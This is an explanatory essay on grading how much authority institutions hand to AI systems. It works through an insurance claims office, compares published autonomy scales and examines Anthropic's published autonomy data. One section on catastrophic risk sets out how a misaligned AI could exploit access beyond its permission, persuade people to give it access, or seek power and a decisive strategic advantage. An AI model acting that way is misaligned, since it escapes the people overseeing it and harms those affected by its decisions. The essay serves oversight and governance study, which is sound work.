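# Grading how much authority AI systems hold, from advice to unreviewed action

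## Advice, approval and unreviewed action

Integration depth is how much of a decision an institution has handed to an AI system. It differs from adoption, which is the number of institutions that use such systems, and high adoption is little evidence of deep integration. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview from an American health policy organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in which 84% used AI or machine learning in their health business, for work ranging from disease management programmes to decisions on whether to cover a treatment. That figure would be the same whether all of those companies used AI only to write notes for staff or let it refuse claims without human review.

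Suppose a patient sends an insurer a $350 bill for a blood test. A clerk handles the claim, and the insurer has an AI system that can read the bill, the patient's policy and the doctor's notes. The insurer can divide the work between the clerk and the AI system in three ways.

An insurer can have the AI system write the clerk a memo. The memo might note that the policy covers the test only for certain diagnoses, that the doctor mentions bone pain, and that the case for payment looks weak. The clerk considers the memo and the rest of the file, decides for herself, and enters the payment or refusal. In advisory use like this, the AI informs or recommends, and a person makes the decision and carries it out.

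Or the system can prepare the whole decision. It fills in the amount, drafts the letter to the patient and queues both for the clerk to approve or refuse. This is human approval, in which the AI prepares a specific action that takes effect only if a person accepts it.

If the insurer removes the clerk's review queue, the system pays the bill or sends the refusal itself, and the clerk hears of the case only if the patient complains. This is unreviewed action, meaning that the AI's action takes effect before any person has examined it. A later appeal or audit doesn't change the level of authority, because the definition depends on whether someone examined the action before it took effect.

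A rough way to tell whether an office's AI system acts without review is to see what happens when the clerk stays home. If the system acts unreviewed, patients still get their payments and refusals. If it only advises, or needs the clerk's approval, no claim goes through until the clerk returns. Advice and approval differ in how much work it takes the clerk to agree with the system. A clerk who follows the system's memo still has to produce a decision, while approving a finished decision takes only a click.

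The level of authority is set for each kind of decision, so it can vary within one piece of software. An insurer may let the system pay small bills unreviewed but send every refusal to the clerk. Several American states now push insurers towards that split. KFF describes state laws under which only a licensed health care provider may issue a denial. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, Iowa's version took effect in July 2026 and lets insurers use AI for the first review of a request, but not as the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade.

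A single insurance claim can also involve more than one level of AI authority. The trade outlet Coverager describes a product called Voltaire, which assembles policy language and drafts the insurer's letters, while the insurer's claims operation decides on coverage and reviews the drafts. An insurer that reports Voltaire on Tool 4.0, an evaluation form from insurance regulators, has to say whether the product counts as support, augmentation, automation or some combination at different stages.

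### Capability, access, permission and authority

When people call a claims system "powerful" or "autonomous", they may mean any of several things that vary separately. Capability is what the system can do, such as tell a justified blood test from a wasteful one. Access is what it can reach, such as patient records, the payments account and outgoing mail. Permission is what it may do under the company's rules and the law. Authority depends on whose judgment settles the outcome.

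Ordinary carelessness can give a system more access than it has permission to use. Engineers who install the memo-writing system might give it the clerk's own login because that is the quickest way to let it read the files. The system can then send money, although it is authorised only to write memos. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's technical access can exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. Someone grading the claims office therefore has to check the system's login as well as the policy manual.

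Permission and authority are easy to confuse. The insurer's old payments program has permission to move money but decides nothing, because it only carries out what the clerk has entered. The memo-writing system has no permission to pay claims, but it may in effect decide nearly all of them if the clerk always follows its recommendations. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats authority as specific to each action, so one participant may have the right to propose, another to approve and another to stop the work. The paper is about research teams that mix people and AI, where an AI critic can find a fault in an experiment but have no right to halt it.

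That critic is one case of capability without authority. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that a system's autonomy, meaning how far its designers intend it to run without its user, is a design choice that need not follow from its capability. They imagine an agent that can call only a calculator but works through calculations unsupervised in the background all day, and contrast it with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The claims system under advisory use could be like the second agent. It might have more knowledge of medicine and contract law than the clerk and still decide no claims, provided that she reads each file and makes the decision herself.

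Companies do hold capable systems back in this way. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil use one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation allows it to do. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature first. They rate a data engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately keep it at a lower level of permission. Capability also limits permission in their scheme, so a model that can only recognise patterns gets the lowest permission level.

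That ceiling is a rule that a careful company imposes on itself. A company can let even a simple program make the final decision, and the American insurer Cigna appears to have come close to doing so. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The system used a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. When a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and a company doctor signed the denial.

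According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims by this method over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Cigna disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, which it approves automatically when the diagnosis codes are correct. If both accounts are correct, the same list was used to pay some claims without review and to refuse others that doctors had barely reviewed.

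The $350 blood test in this case was a vitamin D test for a patient with bone pain. Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial at all.

### Formal and real authority

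Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. The clerk has it when, under the insurer's rules or the law, her acceptance turns a proposal into a decision.

Real authority is effective control over a decision, regardless of who has the right to make it. When a clerk reviews an AI system's decisions, she has real authority if her judgment can change the outcome. Otherwise, the system has it.

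The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) observe that shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. Their model explains why rubber-stamping can be rational for a superior who is short of time or information.

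With several hundred other proposals waiting, the clerk clicks "approve" without reading the system's proposal to refuse the blood test. The insurer's log now records a human decision, with her name and the time. But she would also have approved a proposal to pay, so nothing she knew or thought affected the outcome. She still has formal authority, since she could have clicked "refuse", but real authority has passed to the system. The office is working much as it would under unreviewed action, with a short delay.

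Approval is nominal, or a rubber stamp, when a person gives it on record but would rarely stop a bad proposal. The log alone does not show which approvals are nominal, because a clerk who reads the whole file and agrees with the system's proposed refusal leaves the same entry as one who approves it unread. A high approval rate does not settle the question either, since a careful clerk will also approve most proposals if the system is usually right.

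Nominal approval also shifts blame to the person who gives it. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the insurer rejects them on medical grounds, so each PXDX letter carried a doctor's signature. Zheng, Pan and Lan warn that when a human check has become a formality, the person doing it may have to answer for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

The clerk can read carefully and still lose real authority. If the system chooses what appears on her screen and leaves out the doctor's remark about bone pain, she will refuse the claim even after studying everything she is shown. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI in management, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. This applies to memos as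 much as to finished decisions. The three levels therefore describe the formal arrangement and do not always rank systems by real authority, since a memo that the clerk always follows can carry more real authority than a proposal that she checks.

### Why arguments about catastrophic risk need a grade

It is slightly inaccurate to say that Cigna's list held authority, because people wrote it. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage. They estimated that this would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that the company had been paying and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. The control that doctors lost went to those officials, and a regulator could in principle find them and ask for their reasons. If an AI system learned its behaviour in training, a regulator cannot trace its decisions to people and their reasons in the same way. The system may also be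 misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In that case, the control that the clerk loses may go to nobody at the insurer.

Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI extend this possibility much further. The fear is that a misaligned system could compete with humans for power and, at the extreme, gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what counts as such an advantage depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Whether a system could gain one may therefore depend on its starting position as well as on how clever it is. Its starting position is the access, resources and authority it holds when it begins to seek power. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential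 Risk?* (2022), lists starting position among the factors that determine how much money such a system could control. Adoption figures don't record starting position. A survey would count a thousand insurers whose clerks read a system's memos the same as a thousand whose systems pay claims without review, although a misaligned system would start with far more authority in the second group.

How much weight a system's starting position deserves is open to dispute. A sufficiently capable system might break into the payments account or persuade someone to give it access, making its official level matter less, while a weak system could have access for years and do nothing with it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat effective power as a function of capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, together with the surrounding institutions and controls. They do not specify the function's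 form or assume that more of any one factor always means more risk. This is reasonable without evidence on how the factors combine, but it gives graders a list of factors to examine without a way to score them.

Grading the claims office raises two questions. The first is how to score nominal approval. An office where the clerk approves without reading could be graded as human approval based on its procedures, as unreviewed action based on its results, or as something in between. The second is which levels of authority matter strategically. A misaligned system might gain a great deal from acting unreviewed, or it might do nearly as well with advice that everyone follows.

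## Choosing a scale

Engineers have been dividing the range between advice and unreviewed action since the 1970s, mostly into more than three steps. Their scales differ in what they measure and how finely, so a reader who hears that a product is "level 4" needs to know which scale is meant. The claims office with human approval is a convenient case to rate on each scale.

### Ten levels

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In paraphrase, the levels are:

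1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
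7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to tell anyone.

The approved claim is at level 5. Advisory use covers levels 2 to 4, and the memo that finds the case for payment weak would be at level 3 or 4, depending on whether it also presents the alternatives. The insurer's old payments program, which moves money after the clerk has made all the decisions, is at level 1.

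From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person is told. An insurer that moves from level 7 to level 8 hands over no further decisions, but it stops notifying the clerk of each one. That may matter a great deal for catching errors. The move from level 5 to level 6 is also one step on the scale, but it is a different kind of change because it removes the need for the clerk's consent.

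The wording also varies between published copies. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, has a revised list in which the machine still performs the physical operation at level 1. In a version from 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1.

### Four stages

That later version, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It proposes grading a system separately on each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic, because the level of automation can differ between stages.

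In the approved version of the claims office, the system collects the bill, the policy and the doctor's notes by itself, so gathering is close to fully automatic. Analysis is too, since the system compares the diagnosis with the policy's conditions. Choosing the action is at level 5, because the system proposes an action for the clerk to approve. Carrying it out is almost fully automatic, because the software sends the money and the letter once she clicks.

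The memo version has the same high grades for gathering and analysis. Choosing is at level 3 or 4, and carrying out is manual because the clerk types in the payment herself. An insurer that replaces memos with prepared decisions therefore moves up only a step or two on choosing but most of the way on carrying out. The same change looks small on the ten-level scale.

The ten-level table in the 2000 paper covers only the selection of decisions and actions, as its heading in MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* indicates. For information gathering and analysis, the method provides a continuum with only its two ends named, so a grader must describe in words where the system falls.

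### Five levels

Most recent scales for AI agents have five levels, defined in different ways. Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's role, using the example of an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who splits the work with the agent and can edit the agent's part or take it over. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives opinions and asks for changes while the agent plans and does most of the work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example on the format it has picked for the report. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch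 but has no other control.

The approved claim looks like level 4, since the clerk comes in only to sign off. However, an agent at level 1 may also suggest an action and wait for approval before executing it. If the clerk runs each case herself and the system offers to fill in the payment at the end, her approval belongs to level 1. The level depends on who directs the work before the approval. The scale therefore helps describe the clerk's daily work, but it is a poor guide to whether a payment can go out without her.

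This framework can also mislead anyone grading human oversight, because a "user" can be a person or another AI agent. An agent at level 4 may therefore have a machine as its approver, with no human approval at all.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding how to deploy AI agents, number their levels from 0 to 4, which makes five:

- 0, Assist: the agent finds and presents information but has no mandate to recommend a course of action.
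- 1, Recommend: the agent recommends, and a person decides and acts.
- 2, Act with Approval: each consequential action outside the system needs explicit human approval, though the agent can read and prepare freely.
- 3, Bounded Autonomous: the agent carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval, and refers cases at the boundary to a person.
- 4, High-Authority Autonomous: the agent coordinates broader tasks under general supervision.

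The approved claim is at level 2. Cuneo and colleagues' own example is an imaginary banking assistant that explains an electricity bill and offers to pay it. It can look at the account without asking, but the client must approve every payment, and changing the payee after approval requires new approval. Cuneo and colleagues assign a level to each action and put the binding details (the permitted accounts, tools and limits) in a separate document. They warn against reading the level as a score for capability or risk.

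*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapts a third five-level scale from 1990s work by the human factors researchers Endsley and Kiris. The scale is based on who decides and who acts. At level 1 the AI has no part in the task, and at level 2 it makes suggestions. At level 3 it can do the work, but the result takes effect only after a person signs off. At level 4 it decides and acts by default, but a person can veto it. At level 5 it decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The approved claim is at level 3.

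Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil also put human approval at the third of five levels of permission. The levels are nicknamed for the human's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". The third level also includes some actions that nobody approves, provided the company can reverse them or limit the damage.

### One approval, several numbers

The same click by the same clerk is therefore level 5 of 10, level 4 of 5, level 3 of 5, or level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Rescaling does not remove the differences. Approval is 44% of the way up Sheridan and Verplank's list, 50% of the way up the AI-GRACE scale and 75% of the way up that of Feng and colleagues. These percentages differ only because the researchers put different numbers of steps above and below approval.

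Depending on the scale, "level 4" could describe a memo with a single recommendation (Sheridan and Verplank), a decision awaiting sign-off (Feng and colleagues), a payment that goes out unless someone objects (Choudhuri and colleagues) or an agent running a broad programme of work (Cuneo and colleagues). A contract or regulation that sets a maximum of level 4 therefore sets almost no limit unless it names the scale.

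The table also has a column for an arrangement that is harder to grade, in which the system tells the clerk about a payment and sends it a day later unless she stops it.

| Scale | What sets the level | Approved claim | Claim paid unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | What the computer does, and what it tells the person | 5 | 6 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four stages | How automatic each stage is | 5 for choosing, high for the rest | 6 for choosing, high for the rest |
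| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | The user's role | 4, or 1 if the clerk directs the work | Between 4 and 5 |
| Choudhuri and colleagues, 1 to 5 | Who decides and who acts | 3 | 4 |
| Cuneo and colleagues, 0 to 4 | Which actions the agent may take without approval | 2 | 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | How much independence the company permits | 3 | 3 if reversible, otherwise 4 |

### Actions that go ahead unless someone stops them

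A veto window, in which a payment goes through unless a clerk stops it, does not fit clearly under advice, approval or unreviewed action. It resembles approval because the clerk is told about a specific payment beforehand and can prevent it. But the payment does not need her consent, so if she never opens the notice, it goes through without anyone having examined it.

When staff can't review everything, requiring approval causes delays, while a veto window lets unreviewed actions through. Suppose the system prepares 400 payments a day and the clerk can read 150. Under approval, 250 payments join the backlog each day, and after a five-day week 1,250 patients are waiting. They complain, and the insurer hires another clerk or stops trying to check every payment. Under a one-day veto window, the insurer pays about 250 bills a day that nobody has read, and there is no backlog to alert it to the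 problem.

The scales classify the case differently. Sheridan and Verplank gave it its own level, level 6. Their 1978 wording gives the person plenty of time to step in, while the 2000 version specifies only a restricted time. A payment that a person has a week to stop and one they have ten seconds to stop would both be level 6. On the AI-GRACE scale the case is level 3, because silence is not explicit approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the clerk has more control than an observer, who can only switch off the whole agent, but less than an approver, whose decision the agent waits for.

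Under the ExxonMobil scheme, the level of a veto window depends on what happens if the system is wrong. An insurer can probably recover a mistaken $350 payment, so a veto window on payments could share a level with approval. A mistaken refusal is harder to reverse once the patient has gone without the test, so the same window on refusals might count as a level higher.

A grader with only three levels can again ask what happens when the clerk is absent. The payments still go out, so the arrangement counts as unreviewed action. The grader should also report the length of the window and, if the office records it, the share of notices that anyone opens. If the log shows that the clerk examines every payment before the day is up, those payments were reviewed, and it would be misleading to group that office with one that has no clerk. But that review depends on the clerk's habits, so it could stop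 without any change to the insurer's rules.

### How much autonomy developers say they would accept

Researchers have also used five-level scales to measure opinion. Choudhuri and colleagues asked software developers at Microsoft two open questions about each area of their work: where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They kept answers from 448 developers and split them into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three AI models then used a fixed set of rules to rate the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate in each response, and the majority decided the rating. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models.

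In 74% of responses the developer accepted at most level 3, where the AI can do the work but a person must sign off. Another 10% accepted an optional human veto, and 16% accepted full automation. The median response was level 3 overall, but level 2 for design and planning and for human-facing work such as mentoring. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI go beyond suggestions. "Marking my approval puts my name on it," one wrote about reviewing code.

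The 74% is probably a little high. About 8% of responses fell between two levels, and for this count the researchers assigned each to the lower one. For example, they put developers who wanted AI to do a task but mentioned neither approval nor a veto in level 3. Even if all the ambiguous responses were of that type, about 66% would still clearly be at level 3 or below.

The larger limitation is that the study measures what people say they would accept, which can differ greatly from what they do. A developer who insists on signing off every change may still merge code unread, and another who would welcome full automation may work for a manager who forbids it. The sample also comes from one company, Microsoft, which promotes AI heavily. About 15% of the 8,000 developers who were sent the survey responded, and the researchers dropped more than half of those responses as incomplete, careless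 or too thin to classify. A grader therefore cannot use the figures to determine how much authority AI holds at Microsoft, let alone elsewhere. But they do suggest that working people recognise and care about the line between required and optional sign-off, which is an argument for any scale that marks it.

### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for and found them of little help in designing unmanned vehicles. It thought levels drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also implied that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, when in practice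 it may need a person for some functions while handling others alone, and so be at several levels at once.

The task force wanted designers to drop levels and instead specify which mental tasks fall to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank in the chain of command. It was not calling for tighter human control, since it also complained in the same report that the military makes too little use of autonomy.

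Much of this applies to giving an entire product one number. An average over a system's various decisions may describe none of them. A grader can avoid this by grading each kind of decision separately, as Cuneo and colleagues do with each action. Endsley, who defends levels, takes a similar view in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, assigning a level to each function of a system and allowing it to shift over time.

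Grading each decision separately doesn't answer the objection that one number hides differences between stages. Suppose clerks at two insurers must approve every refusal, but one clerk reads the complete file and the other reads only the AI system's summary. Both arrangements count as human approval and are at level 5 of 10. Only a scale with separate grades for information gathering and analysis would distinguish them.

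Several airlines once trained pilots on a strict hierarchy of automation levels, according to a US aviation working group cited by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). With experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids independently and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

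Jamieson and Skraaning's broader complaint is that levels of automation do not predict how well people perform. The main evidence that they do is a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, most of which tested students on laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning took the four with other participants and added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of these five studies, worse in another, and showed no clear trend in the other three.

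Sheridan himself has rejected some uses of his scale. In a 2018 article cited by Canellas and Haga (2020), he wrote that he never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

### What the defenders answer

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defending the 18-experiment analysis that several of them had written. The analysis had found that as automation increased, people did better and had less work while the system functioned, but they had a poorer grasp of what was going on and did worse when it failed. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

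Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study could not have detected this. Its automation guided operators through test procedures and never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and it is unsurprising that working guidance does not make operators worse at handling a broken valve. The study also had few crews and no measure of routine performance for comparison. Wickens and colleagues concede, however, that their own analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and they consider the question open in those settings.

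The dispute matters less to someone grading a claims office than to someone designing a cockpit. The designer needs to know how people will perform at level 5 compared with level 6, and there is little evidence on that outside the laboratory. The grader only needs to establish whether a payment requires the clerk's consent, which is possible even if levels don't predict performance. If the trade-off is real, though, a grader should expect clerks at highly automated insurers to cope badly when the system goes wrong, and a high grade would be a reason to test for that.

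Jamieson and Skraaning also report a more modest defence from David Kaber, an engineer who has long worked on levels of automation. He concedes that predictions based on the levels are unreliable, but he finds the levels useful and sees no point in discarding them before someone has a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that this attitude keeps people from looking for one. They may be right about design, but for grading, the alternatives on offer mostly involve describing each system at length, and a regulator with 900 descriptions would soon start sorting them into categories.

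Levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, a criticism that Kaber himself lists, as quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. No choice of scale fixes this. A grade of "human approval" records that the clerk had to consent. It does not show whether she, her manager or the software company should answer for a wrong refusal, or whether her consent was more than a formality, a problem that Feng and colleagues also raise but do not solve.

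### Matching the scale to the purpose

Three levels suit a comparison of many institutions. A regulator surveying hundreds of insurers will have written procedures and perhaps some logs. From these it can usually tell whether a person must act before a decision takes effect, but rarely whether a clerk is more of a collaborator or a consultant. Zheng and colleagues argue for few levels with plain meanings because lawyers, engineers and risk staff all have to arrive at the same grade. They settled on five, but their argument supports three at least as well. The drawbacks of three levels are that veto windows need a separate rule and that a system that only finds documents gets the same grade as one that tells the clerk what to do.

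A five-level scale is more useful within an organisation deciding what to permit. A company loosening its control over a system often moves from required approval to an optional veto, then to full automation, and a three-level scale would count those two changes as one. The best choice of five-level scale depends on the job. The AI-GRACE levels suit decisions about permissions because they are defined by which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues' roles suit product design, where it matters how much of the work a user directs. The scale in the Microsoft study is the easiest to use across unrelated tasks, which is why Choudhuri and colleagues chose a single ordered scale over separate stages.

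Grading by stage is worth the effort when a single system could do serious harm, or when someone suspects that the real decision is made before the approval screen appears. It is slow, since an insurer grading 12 kinds of decision at four stages would need 48 grades. The results often cannot be ranked, because one system may control more of the information gathering and another more of the action. Grading by stage could still help an investigator find out why a careful clerk keeps approving bad refusals, because the cause may be in what the system shows her.

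## Sorting decisions by whether a person reviews them

One claims system can hold different levels of authority over different decisions, so the grader first lists the kinds of decision the system makes or influences, then grades each one.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI agents in finance, helps with drawing up the list. It assesses deployments rather than products. A deployment is a particular model version at a particular time, together with its surrounding software, tools, login credentials and accountable owner. The same claims system therefore needs a separate grade at each insurer that buys it, and a new grade when an insurer gives it a more powerful login.

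Hsu and colleagues sort an agent's possible actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard each is to undo. The first classes are reading and analysing. Later ones include drafting, recommending, internal record-keeping, sending messages to outsiders, moving funds and filing reports with regulators. The last two are changing permissions or infrastructure and creating further agents. An office that goes through such a list may find actions it doesn't think of as decisions. For example, the claims system may email doctors to ask for missing records, though no one has decided who approves those emails.

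Two decisions can share a line on the grader's list if the same person reviews them in the same way and a mistake in either would do about as much harm. Refusals of blood tests and refusals of operations should have separate lines, even though they may pass through the same screen, because the harm from a mistake differs. A chain of agents needs a line for what the chain does as a whole. If one agent reads the file, another prepares the payment and a third sends it, the chain pays the claim even though no single agent handles all of it.

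People who work with AI agents already sort decisions by whether a person reviews them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes several customers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, lets an automated check replace his approval for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto checks every step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

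### Rules, permissions and logs

For each kind of decision, the grader writes down what the rules say, what the software permits and what the logs show. The rules are the insurer's policies and any law that applies. Permissions depend on the software's settings and login. The logs show who did what, and in which order. An imaginary month at the claims office might look like this:

| Decision | Rules | Software permits | Logs | Grade |
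|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill under $500 | System may pay | System pays alone | 1,900 paid, none seen first | Unreviewed action |
| Refuse a claim | Clerk must approve | Refusals go out after two days if nobody answers | 240 approved first, 60 sent unanswered | 80% human approval, 20% unreviewed action |
| Ask a doctor for records | None | System sends the email | 410 sent, none seen first | Unreviewed action |
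| Open a fraud case | Investigator decides | System can only write a note | Investigator decided all 40 | Advisory use |

The policy requires the clerk to approve refusals, but the software is set to release any that wait too long, and the logs show that a fifth went out that way. When the records differ, the grader should base the grade on the logs, because they record what happened, while the policy and settings only show what should or could happen. For refusals, the grader should report both the share the clerk approved and the share released without approval, since a level in between wouldn't describe any actual refusal.

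Hsu and colleagues also let evidence of how a system is used override its settings. Their tiers run from T0, for a system that cannot act, to T4, for one that acts within fixed boundaries without approval at the time. At T2 a person approves every material action, but a deployment qualifies only if its log shows reviewers taking time over proposals and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If reviewers accept by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, where the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. A first sorting can only establish whether someone clicked before the action took effect, so telling a reflex from a considered click takes separate tests.

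Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, take the opposite approach and score an agent by inspecting the code that runs it, without running the agent. A grader can do this before the agent has handled any cases and produced logs. At the claims office, the grader would learn that refusals can go out without a response from the clerk, but not whether this happened 60 times in a month or never happened because the clerk always kept up.

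Logs cover only the past and provide little evidence about decisions that come up twice a year. They can also miss a standing risk, such as a memo-writing system that has the clerk's login. If the system has never used the login to move money, the logs support a grade of advisory use, but the grader should record the login next to that grade. Similarly, when a policy specifies read-only access but the credentials allow more, Hsu and colleagues show the conflict in their profile. Where an institution keeps no usable logs, the grader has to use permissions instead and say so.

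A ratio can accompany the grades. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI agents for chemistry, proposes dividing the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. If every line in the table counts as consequential, the office made 2,650 decisions, and its rules required a person to act in 340 of them, or 13%. According to the logs, a person acted in 280 of the decisions, or 11%. The ratio is easy to track monthly, but it weights an email and a refused operation equally. If the system sent another 1,000 emails, the ratio would fall even if the clerk had the same control over refusals.

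### What Anthropic's logs show

Anthropic published figures of this sort for its own products in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. There the researchers could see only individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending an email.

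At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

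Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be true, but the figures don't show that anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September. A user could easily leave the room during a turn that long. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Among its own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

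The users with 750 sessions were unusual too. The researchers counted only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day or more. People who dislike handing over control may have used the product less or stopped using it, so the rise may partly reflect who stayed rather than a change in habits.

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the outside companies and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler.

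The 73% is an estimate of the share of calls with some human involvement, not the share of actions that a person approved. Claude judged each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation, which often contain text by someone who isn't supervising the agent, such as a customer whose message it is moderating. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. They could still miss some review, because a company's staff may check the agent's work in software that Anthropic cannot see. If the claims office ran on Claude and the clerk approved payments in the insurer's own program, Anthropic's data might not show her approval.

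The share of irreversible actions depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose an agent handling an insurance claim opens 30 documents and then sends a refusal letter. Only one of its 31 calls is irreversible, about 3%, yet every claim it refuses ends in a letter that nobody can take back. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where agents make long runs of small edits, and this probably lowers the share. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, though some may have been simulations, since Anthropic could not tell whether a trade ordered by Claude took place.

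This evidence covers one company's models over a few months. The company sells the agents it studied, and in the same study it argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. For a grader, the figures are most useful as a warning against relying on default settings. Claude Code shipped with approval switched on, and a grade based on that default would have been wrong for at least a fifth of sessions.

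### Grades within unreviewed action

Decisions that nobody reviews still differ in what stands between a mistake and its consequences. Four grades cover most cases:

- A person watches and can interrupt. The clerk sees payments as the system makes them and can stop the run. A veto window belongs here if someone opens the notices.
- A person audits afterwards. A supervisor reads a sample of last week's refusals and reverses the bad ones.
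- Limits fixed in advance. Nobody looks at individual cases, but the software cannot pay more than $500 on a bill or $20,000 in a day.
- Nothing. The system acts on whatever its login can reach, and the insurer learns of mistakes from complaints.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring the risk of AI agents, makes some of the same distinctions. It has separate grades for actions that go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes and for actions that a person sees only in a daily review of the logs.

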